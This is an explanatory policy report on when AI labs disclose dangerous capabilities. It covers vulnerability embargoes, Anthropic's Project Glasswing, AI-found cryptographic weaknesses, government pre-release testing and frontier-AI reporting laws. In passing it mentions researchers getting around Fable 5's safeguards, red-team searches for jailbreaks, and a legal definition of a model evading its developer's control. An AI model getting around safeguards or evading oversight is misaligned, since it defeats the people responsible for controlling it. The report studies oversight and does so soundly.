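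| 30 days after a timely patch | Project Zero publishes the details | Users have had time to install the patch |
| 7 days instead of 90 | The maker must patch a flaw that attackers are already using | Users are already coming to harm |

If the software's maker patches a flaw on day 47, Project Zero therefore publishes the details on day 77. It doesn't wait longer, because attackers study patches and soon work out what they repair, while most defenders lack the time to do so.

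The obvious objection to publishing an unpatched flaw is that it helps attackers. In 2015 Google published a flaw in Microsoft's software before Microsoft had repaired it, and Microsoft accused Google of wanting a "gotcha" moment, according to Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice*. Google Project Zero replies that turning one of its reports into a working attack takes much more work, and that anyone able to do it could usually find another flaw. By July 2025 the team had published only 95 of 2,131 flaws without a patch. These figures suggest that software makers can usually meet a deadline, but they come from the team that sets it, and many makers may respond faster to Google than to an unknown researcher.

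Google's Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports early with other organisations that a flaw affects. It found that sharing under embargo led to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. Google's other departments don't normally see the reports early either, even when Google depends on the faulty product. An AI lab that briefs a few chosen partners is engaging in the kind of selective early sharing that Project Zero tries to avoid.

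### Meltdown and Spectre

The best-known dispute over who should have heard first began in June 2017, when Project Zero told Intel and other chip makers about the flaws later called Meltdown and Spectre. The flaws affected most of the world's computers and let a malicious program read passwords and other secrets that the processor should have protected. Several other research teams found the same flaws independently within months.

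Google extended its deadline because chip makers, cloud providers and operating system developers all had to work on the repairs. The companies planned to announce the flaws on 9 January 2018. But outsiders noticed unusual changes to Linux, an operating system whose code anyone can read, and began to guess the reason. The companies went public on 3 January, 216 days after the first report.

The Wall Street Journal later reported that Intel had told selected customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government. The Department of Homeland Security learned of the flaws from the news. Some current and former American officials feared that the Chinese government had learned of them from these customers, but the newspaper reported no evidence that anyone had misused the information. Joyent, a small American cloud company, also found out from the news,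 and its technology chief complained that larger competitors had gotten a six-month head start.

Intel told members of Congress that it had not alerted the government's computer emergency team because it had no sign that attackers were using the flaws. That would be a reasonable answer if the government's only role were to respond to attacks, but security agencies also run their own computers and could have judged whether it was wise to tell the Chinese customers.

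Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, had meanwhile sold shares and options worth about $39 million in late November 2017, five months after Intel learned of the flaws. He kept 250,000 shares, the minimum Intel required. Intel said the sale had nothing to do with the flaws and followed a preset trading plan, but Krzanich had adopted it only a month earlier. Two senators asked for an investigation. No authority announced charges, and he resigned in June 2018 over a past relationship with an employee. Since 2023, SEC rules have required executives to wait at least 90 days between adopting such a plan and trading under it.

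The long embargo gave the largest companies time to prepare, but in January Intel had to tell customers to stop installing some of its first patches because they made computers restart unexpectedly.

### The St. Jude Medical pacemakers

In 2016, MedSec took its findings about security flaws in St. Jude's heart devices to the investment firm Muddy Waters, for a fee that depended on how much the firm earned by betting against St. Jude's stock. MedSec's chief executive, Justine Bone, said she feared that St. Jude would ignore a private report. Muddy Waters left the technical details out of its published claims, which made the method harder for attackers to copy but left doctors less able to judge the danger.

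Researchers at the University of Michigan soon questioned one of the claims, because a working device could produce the same error messages if it was not connected correctly. But in January 2017 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) confirmed that an intruder could tamper with the devices through the transmitter patients kept at home, and St. Jude released a patch. That August the FDA approved a further update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States, and patients had to visit a clinic to receive it. The agency knew of no patients who had been harmed by an attack.

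The FDA also found that St. Jude had mishandled an outside security assessment from 2014, so MedSec had some reason to distrust the company. But it could have reported the flaws to the FDA, or given St. Jude a deadline and then published. Going to an investor gave the warning financial backing, but it also gave MedSec and the investor a reason to exaggerate the danger. Patients had to decide whether to trust their implants while the people warning them stood to profit if St. Jude's shares fell.

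### Project Glasswing

Anthropic partly followed this tradition when it gave selected organisations its Mythos model to find and repair flaws. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco and Apple; the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, so they could test their own systems and open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

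By the announcement on 7 April, many partners had already used the model for "several weeks", so their access began in March or earlier, probably before the leak of 26 March. Anthropic mentioned "ongoing discussions" with US officials but did not say when they began, so it is unclear whether the partners or the government heard first.

The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic described some flaws that the software's makers had already patched. For many others it published only a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the details. Nobody can work out the details from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can check that they match it. The company could later prove what it had known in April without helping attackers in the meantime.

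The original agreements restricted what partners could tell others. Babu reports in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* that Anthropic said there had never been a separate secrecy agreement for Glasswing. Partners had asked for confidentiality because they were about to share sensitive findings and feared that attackers would target them.

But a promise of confidentiality can also stop one company from warning another. A bank that found a flaw in software that hospitals also used might hesitate to tell them because of its agreement. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of Congress, objected in a letter that Tech Brew quotes: "No entity should be contractually restricted from warning others". In May 2026 Anthropic changed the terms to let partners say they were taking part and share findings, tools and code with other companies, regulators, open-source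 maintainers, the press and the public, as long as they followed the usual norms of responsible disclosure.

Those norms generally give a maker 90 days to repair a flaw, so every report from a partner could start another deadline. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). That is nearly five times as many as Project Zero had reported under deadline in its history up to July 2025. The two counts may use different standards, but the gap shows why a deadline that suits a human research team could overwhelm a volunteer who maintains a small open-source program. Anthropic described checking, disclosing and patching as the bottleneck.

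### Time to patch and unequal protection

Early access is easiest to justify for companies whose software millions of others use. When Microsoft patches Windows, a dentist who has never heard of Glasswing is safer after the next update. Giving the model to every dentist in April would have protected few of them, since they can't patch Windows, and would have made it far easier for an attacker to obtain the model.

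Early access is harder to justify for partners that mainly protect themselves. JPMorganChase can repair its own systems, and a successful attack on it could hurt many people, but its head start does little for a smaller bank. Tech Brew reported that OpenAI and the French company Mistral were offering similar models to organisations that felt left out, such as European banks. Partners also gained prestige, and shares in CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks rose when Anthropic named them. Four of the launch partners, including Amazon and Google, were Anthropic shareholders. All four make widely used software or hardware, so Anthropic had good reasons to include them anyway, but no outsider could check how it chose them.

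On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in industries it had largely missed the first time, such as power, water and health care. It estimated that an attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners had to meet its security requirements before they could start. A week after adding them, Anthropic released Fable 5, the safeguarded version of Mythos, to the public. A water company on the new list therefore had a head start of at most seven days, compared with more than two months for the launch partners. Fable 5's safeguards limited the danger, but Amazon's researchers had found a way around them by 11 June.

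*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommended a more systematic way to put defenders first, called "differential access". A developer would open its less dangerous cyber capabilities widely and restrict the most dangerous to vetted defenders. Some defenders would have access even in the most restrictive case. OpenAI did something similar with its Astra model. In September it announced that Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that trusted testers would get the strongest abilities first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

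Defenders can use a head start only if they have staff to act on it. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes an open letter in which more than 100 companies said organisations had "a limited window" to strengthen their defences. Several signatories, including Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division, also sell security products, so they stood to gain from a sense of urgency. Many small hospitals and water plants could not make much use of Mythos even if they had it, because they need someone to install the patches. A lab that wants to protect them could do more by paying for that work than by adding them to its list of testers.

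### Why a capability is harder to embargo

A vulnerability embargo can end once users have installed the patch, but patching doesn't remove a model's ability to find more flaws. Partners with early access can repair the flaws the model finds now, but they will keep writing new code, and a better model will find flaws that this one missed. For a dangerous capability in biology, the equivalent of a patch might be a vaccine or stricter screening of DNA orders, which could take years.

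The embargo is likely to end when somebody else builds a similar model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. OpenAI announced Astra's rating three months later. A lab can only estimate when its rivals will catch up, so a defender who is promised a year may get a few months.

Coordinated disclosure also relies on an outside researcher who finds a flaw and can force the maker to respond by threatening to publish it. A lab that finds a dangerous capability in its own model is both the finder and the maker, so nobody outside can hold it to a deadline. Anthropic set its own deadline by promising to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned from Glasswing, but it could choose which findings to include.

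The comparison holds better for the individual flaws. Each flaw is in a product whose maker can repair it, and a lab can report it under the ordinary rules without revealing how powerful its model is. A lab could also report a large batch of flaws before it announces the model. However, the number and quality of the reports would probably make the recipients suspect that the lab has a powerful model, and some recipients might own shares or know people who do.

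### The chance of a leak

An embargo becomes harder to keep as more organisations join it and as it lasts longer. Suppose 50 organisations know a secret, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in any week. Over 13 weeks, about the length of a 90-day deadline, there are 650 opportunities for a leak (50 × 13). The probability of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^650, or about 48%.

In general, if each of n organisations has a weekly chance p of leaking, the chance of a leak within t weeks is 1 − (1 − p)^(n × t). With p at 0.1%, the results are:

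| Organisations that know | 4 weeks | 13 weeks | 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 6% | 12% |
| 50 | 18% | 48% | 73% |
| 200 | 55% | 93% | 99% |

The first Glasswing group had about 50 members, and the expansion in June brought the total to about 200. The 0.1% weekly chance of a leak is invented, and no public data show the real figure, which would certainly differ between organisations. A careless partner with thousands of employees might be a greater risk than all the others together. If so, leaving out that partner would help more than shortening the embargo. The lab can also leak information, as Anthropic did in March.

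The harm from a leak also depends on what is still secret. After 7 April everyone knew that Mythos existed, so the remaining secrets were the unpatched flaws and the means of using the model. Each partner knew mainly about the flaws in its own systems, so one leak would not have revealed them all. But when the main secret is that an attack is possible at all, a single leak reveals it.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of late 2026

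By late 2026, researchers testing unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies wrote that they had "promptly" reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026). They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods.

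The public knew nothing about this for months. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the labs and the Trump administration had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption.

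On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. It disclosed that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some systems in use. Late that night eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, backed the warning. They did so after private briefings, according to an Axios report quoted in Political Wire's *Eight Tech Giants Make Urgent AI Encryption Warning* (2026). Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that his company had been briefed. Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) quotes him as writing, "No, we can't give you all the details yet."

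The labs told the government first. Some large companies heard before the public, which got a warning without details. It is unknown whether any investor was told in confidence. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, when it had probably already reported at least some of its findings. Because it is not publishing exact dates, outsiders can't confirm this or check how promptly it told the government.

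This case suits coordinated disclosure better than Mythos does, because a repair already exists. The companies say the weaknesses don't affect the new post-quantum standards. But replacing the old methods everywhere will take years, so a 90-day deadline would be far too short. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. Ordinary companies have the same advice but know much less about how urgent it is.

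The brief public warning caused confusion. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA described "a significant threat" in its release, while the NSA and two other government bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" in a joint statement. Otto linked the alert to research that Anthropic had published two days earlier, but the labs later explained that the two were unrelated. Within a day, experts were also publishing guesses about what the weaknesses were, which could help an attacker choose where to look.

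Anthropic does not keep all such work secret. In July it published two other cryptographic attacks in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), and explained that they did not currently affect any system in use. Security researchers ordinarily do much the same, publishing freely when nobody has anything to repair.

The government reportedly wanted to restrict the research as well as the results. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine any later work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. Faisal (2026) notes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the newspaper relied on unnamed sources. VandeHei also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, but could not establish whether every lab had complied. Some intelligence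 officials feared that China might steal the work. Barrett (2026) reported on 8 December in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the agency had denied slowing AI.

The labs' joint statement announced no pause and cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports holding back discoveries that threaten systems in use while experts assess them and prepare repairs. But she opposes slowing the research itself, because cryptography becomes trustworthy by surviving attempts to break it, and because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs. She has a commercial interest in the field, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

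Her argument is strong if foreign labs are close to the same results. If they are well behind and could catch up mainly by stealing American work, a pause might give defenders some time. The public doesn't know which is true, though the NSA may.

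## Giving governments access to a model before its release

The labs told the NSA what their models had found about encryption, but an agency's experts have to use a model themselves to discover what else it can do. Since 2023, several governments have tried, mostly through persuasion, to get their testers access to frontier models before the public can buy them.

Pre-deployment notification means telling a government body about a model or its capabilities before the model is released. Companies and reporters often use words such as "review" for four different arrangements. With notice, officials learn that a model exists and roughly when it will come out, so they can prepare, but they have to rely on the company's account of the danger. With test results, they can question the company's methods, but they won't learn about anything the company didn't test. With access, the government's own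 experts can look for dangers the company didn't test for, but access doesn't by itself give officials the power to delay a release. With approval, the company may not release the model until officials agree.

### The 2023 promises and the first reporting duty

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would have insiders and outsiders test their models before release. They also promised to share information about risks with governments, but they did not promise to give any government a model.

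President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed that October, made part of this compulsory. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which was more than any known model had used at the time. They had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their safety tests. The order therefore gave officials notice and test results, starting before a model was finished, but no access to the model and no power to approve it. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finalised it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump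 Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*.

At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading labs agreed that governments should be able to test new models before release. The UK's AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025) could request models but had no legal power to demand them. Nearly six months after the summit, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only one of the biggest labs to have given the institute anything like early access. Cooperation had improved by late 2024, when the British institute and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before the companies released them.

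The next dispute involved Google, which made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in March 2025 and published a first, brief safety report on it about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking promises it had made at a second summit, in Seoul, including one to be open about how governments take part in testing. Google replied that it was keeping its promises and that the British institute had tested the model. According to press accounts, however, the institute received the model only after the public did. The Seoul promises set no deadline for giving governments access to a model, so there was no rule that could settle the argument.

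### What the CAISI agreements provide

The American counterpart, now called CAISI, has agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026, four weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. CAISI has renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

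The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, describes the agreements in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. They let CAISI evaluate models before and after release and do research with the companies. Developers "frequently" give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so its testers can measure what the underlying model can do instead of how well it refuses. Experts from other agencies may take part, and some testing can take place in classified facilities. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

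The announcement does not mention a minimum testing period, a duty to submit every model or a power to delay a release. The agreements give the government access on terms the companies accepted, and a company could presumably withdraw.

### The executive order of June 2026

Because of Mythos, the White House wanted to go further, though officials disagreed about how far. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested licensing models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. The technology industry and other White House officials objected. An abandoned draft would have asked developers to give the government their most capable models up to 90 days before release, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026).

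On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed a milder version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Its third section gave several agencies 60 days to set up two things.

The first was a classified benchmark for measuring how well AI models can attack and defend computer systems, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Agencies may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, being able to help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify a model. CAISI's agreements cover national security risks in general.

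The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The government's access is subject to terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure.

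In the order, the 30 days end when the partners get the model, although press reports usually describe them as a period before public release. Suppose a lab plans to give a model to partner companies on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November. The government could have it from 1 September, 61 days before the public. Thirty days is a maximum, so a lab that gave officials the model for one afternoon would still comply with the wording.

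A one-month window fits the speed of the industry better than a 90-day one. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June and its successor, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, 84 days later. With a 90-day window, officials would have had to receive the second model before the first was released. But a month is a short time to find abilities that the developer's own staff may have missed.

The section ends by ruling out any reading that would authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Formally, the order offers developers a way to notify officials and give them access, but it gives officials no power of approval.

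### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework. On 3 August, a White House official announced that it was complete but would not describe its contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the final text with a larger group of companies, which included Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, according to the AI Now Institute. The officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the text, so even the participating companies have had to work largely from memory.

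The public's information about the framework comes from people who were briefed on it. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that it covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either condition. In September, one source described the definition to Axios as the government telling industry "you know what I mean". During the government's 30 days with the model, it would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part, with no single office in charge. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the finished product.

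A nearly finished model has its final safeguards, so testers can try to break the version customers will get. But by then the company has already trained the model and probably promised it to customers, and has only weeks to respond if the testers find something alarming.

The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Early warning would be especially valuable for open models because a developer can't take back published weights. The administration may have reasoned that the strongest American models are closed and that Chinese developers of open models would not volunteer for an American review. That reasoning holds only as long as no American company publishes the weights of a model that can do what Mythos does.

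No official has fully explained the secrecy. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. When Axios raised this, the White House official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Fortune (2026) could not establish whether the motive was national security, a wish to do without input from outside researchers and experts, or something else. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling". In September, organisations from the left and the right jointly asked for the framework to be published, in a letter first shared with Semafor. It was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not find out, including which models the framework covers.

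There is a good case for keeping the benchmark secret. Attackers could learn from published tests which abilities the NSA considers most dangerous, and a developer could train a model to score just under the threshold. But neither reason applies to procedural rules, such as which office a company should contact or how it can contest a decision. A small lab needs to know those rules before it builds a model that might be covered. People familiar with the briefings told Semafor that companies not included might not volunteer because they knew too little. Nolan (2026) reported critics' concern that Washington was quietly deciding who got a head start, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that most open-source developers had not seen the text. The White House responded that it was talking to "many more" companies than the three largest labs.

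### GPT-5.6 and the reviews that followed

The government's most detailed known review of a model before its wide release predates the framework. OpenAI began showing officials GPT-5.6 around late May, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed it at the White House in early June. The company thought it might have to release the model in stages. It did not expect the government to approve each early customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

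On 24 June Altman told his staff that the release of GPT-5.6 would be limited at the government's request, The Information reported. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office had made the request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source explained that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. The same day, Altman spoke to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

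The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. Axios reported that the government had approved them, but OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* only that their participation "has been shared with the government". OpenAI's own tests put the model below the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. GPT-5.6 found flaws in the browsers Chromium and Firefox, and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI objected to making such a process the "long-term default", arguing that it kept the best tools from defenders and everyone else.

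CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer CAISI's questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light. In Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official disputed the phrase, saying "No such permission is required or granted". OpenAI released the model widely two days later, 13 days after the preview began.

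Less is known about the other reviews of 2026.

| Model | Known government testing before release | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (9 June) | US government and UK institute | US export controls from 12 to 30 June |
| GPT-5.6 (26 June) | A month of previews for US officials; CAISI tests during the limited preview | Wide release on 9 July |
| Mythos 5.1 (1 September) | US bodies, but not the UK institute | Release to approved partners only |
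| GPT-6 Astra (September) | UK institute | Wide release, with the strongest cyber abilities going first to trusted testers |

Early testing did not protect Anthropic from the export controls. According to Quartz, the company said that the US government, the British institute and other outsiders had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Amazon's researchers then found a much narrower way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government acted within a day of hearing about it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), CAISI's researchers tested the original and repaired safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If the company summarized their view accurately, the officials who knew the model best were less worried than those who ordered the controls.

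When the controls ended, Anthropic promised in a blog post to give the government early access to any model that "materially" advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards. It also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks. In February, the company had removed from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* a promise to notify the government, which these new promises partly restored.

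Anthropic did not give the British institute the next model, Mythos 5.1, before its September launch, the Financial Times reported. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the newspaper as saying that this had never happened with a major model, which is hard to reconcile with the Gemini dispute. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* limits the claim to Anthropic's models. Anthropic gave no reason. British officials feared that American labs were becoming protectionist.

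The secret framework may have played a part, since it is not known whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner. But at about the same time, OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the framework probably doesn't forbid such sharing altogether. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) had argued in July that shutting out foreign safety institutes leaves everyone, including the United States, with weaker evidence. The British testers have spent nearly three years learning how to break these models, and a flaw they miss because they never saw the model will affect American users too.

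### Pressure behind a voluntary scheme

Critics on the left and the right argue that the American scheme is voluntary in name only. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress notes that the government forced Anthropic's models off the market on 12 June and that, two weeks later, OpenAI accepted limits it did not want. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result an involuntary system of preapproval. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market group, told Semafor that the system could prove more arbitrary than anything the Biden administration had done.

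The White House replies that companies alone decide when to release a model, and the text of the order supports this. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also describes its own case as voluntary and different from Anthropic's. OpenAI began working with the administration on GPT-5.6 before the export controls, so fear of them can't explain all of its cooperation. Still, refusing the request in late June would have been risky for any company.

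Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that courts would quickly stop a real permit system, because the president would need a statute to create one and the order cites none. Courts could therefore protect a company that was formally refused permission, but they could do little for one that gave in to pressure over the telephone, because there would be no decision for a judge to review. Officials also have other laws to use when persuasion fails, as the export controls show.

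Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model, and that its action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. This would give officials more formal authority than they have now and make that authority harder to use in secret. The NYU Stern Center sees the classified benchmark as a foundation for such a system, because a government has to be able to recognise dangerous models before it can regulate them.

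### Choosing the trusted partners

Companies that get a model early can use it to repair their software and to build products before their competitors do. Conner imagines a president secretly giving one political party's national committee early access before an election and refusing the other, or holding back one lab's model while a rival lab, in which the president's family had invested, sold its own. CEI's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, from a free-market think tank, also raises the issue of the government's growing role in selecting partners.

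Nobody has shown that the administration chose any partner for political reasons. The government also has a legitimate interest in who receives a powerful hacking tool, and the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that should benefit. Leaving the choice to the lab is not clearly better, since four of the launch partners Anthropic chose for Project Glasswing were its shareholders. Publishing the selection criteria, and the names once the model is out, would address much of the objection to both arrangements. OpenAI's announcement of the GPT-5.6 preview included neither the criteria nor the names.

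### Leaks, scarce testers and spies

Every agency that handles an unreleased model is another place from which someone could steal it, and a version with its safeguards removed would be more useful to a thief than the released product. The reported access logs and secure facilities are a sensible way to reduce this risk, but they are less effective at keeping information about the model's capabilities secret. An official who has watched the model break into a system could easily tell someone about it, and the logs would not record that conversation.

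Testing also takes people with rare skills. CAISI had done 40 evaluations by May 2026, about two a month since its first agreements, and some models need weeks of work. To help, OpenAI sent experts to Washington, and Anthropic has promised staff and computing power for government tests. This speeds up testing but makes the testers depend on the company whose model they are judging. The order directs the government to hire more cybersecurity specialists, but they would ease the shortage only if enough of them joined the teams that test models.

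The NSA's role raises a different worry, because a model that finds unknown flaws is as useful for spying on foreign computers as for protecting American ones. For years the agency used a flaw in Microsoft Windows without telling the company, and warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen its tool for exploiting the flaw. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. The stolen tool appeared online in April, and in May criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England.

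Defenders of the NSA's role can reply that few other agencies know as much about what attackers can do. The order also creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to find flaws with industry's help and get them patched. The framework is supposed to include terms on how the government may use a model. Those terms could forbid agencies from using a lab's unreleased model for spying, but they are secret, so neither the public nor foreign customers can tell whether they do.

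### Investors and internal deployment

The order has no rule about investors. Its nondisclosure terms concern what the government does with its access, and nothing in the order stops a lab from describing a model to its shareholders first. A lab could brief a fund in May, begin the government's 30 days of access in August and still comply with the order. A strategic investor could also be one of the trusted partners and get the model itself before the public does.

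Neither the order nor securities law settles who hears about a dangerous capability first. The simplest defence of this gap in the order is that it is about computer security, and the SEC already regulates what companies tell investors. The framework could fill the gap with a one-sentence request that developers who want a model reviewed notify the government before giving any investor a capability briefing. The unpublished text may already contain a similar request, although no account of it mentions one.

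Internal deployment is a larger omission, because the government gets its 30 days only if a lab plans to release the model to partners. A lab that uses a model only for its own research may keep it for months without reaching the stage where the framework calls for giving officials access. Chatham House also notes that restricting models just before release does not slow the development of new ones. Under Executive Order 14110, developers had to report while they were training a model, whether or not they meant to sell it.

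The order does allow a developer to approach the government about a model still under development, but officials have given companies a reason to wait by encouraging them to submit nearly finished versions. However, Axios reports that the framework would limit employees' access to a model during the 30-day review. If that means the developer's own staff, the framework would restrict internal use for at most a month, after those employees may already have been working with the model every day.

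## Legal duties to report capabilities and incidents to regulators

Under the executive order of June 2026, an American lab can choose whether to show the federal government a model. Labs have less choice under other laws. The European Union's rules for the largest models have applied since August 2025 and California's since January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. None of these laws requires a lab to report promptly that it has found a dangerous capability in an unreleased model. The duties depend on how much computing power the lab used for training, the model's release date, set reporting dates, or harm that has already happened.

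The table compares the main duties. The European deadlines for model reports and incidents come from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that gives developers one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

| Duty | Trigger | Who must report | To whom | How fast | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: incident report | A "critical safety incident" | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger | Anonymised yearly totals |
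| California: internal-use summary | An assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | Such developers with revenue above $500 million | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Nothing |
| California: transparency report | Release of a new or substantially changed model | All such developers; only those above $500 million must include risk results | The public | By the time of release | The report, with any redactions |
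| New York: incident report | The same incidents as in California | The same developers, if the model has a link to New York | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger | Anonymised yearly totals |
| EU: notification | A model with "high-impact capabilities", presumed above 10^25 operations | Its developer | European Commission | Two weeks | The model's name on a list |
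| EU: model report | Release in the EU, and important changes later | Developers that signed the code | AI Office | By release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce the risk |
| EU: serious incident report | Serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach | Developers of models with systemic risk | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 to 15 days under the code | Usually nothing |

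Officials can learn about a model before its release from the European notification or an internal-use summary. Transparency reports and European model reports arrive around the time of release, and most incident reports come after something has gone wrong. Discovering a dangerous capability can by itself trigger a report in one situation, when the discovery undermines a developer's case that the risks of a model already on the market are acceptable. A developer that has signed the European code must then update its report on that model.

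### California's SB 53

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Most of the Act's duties concern "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

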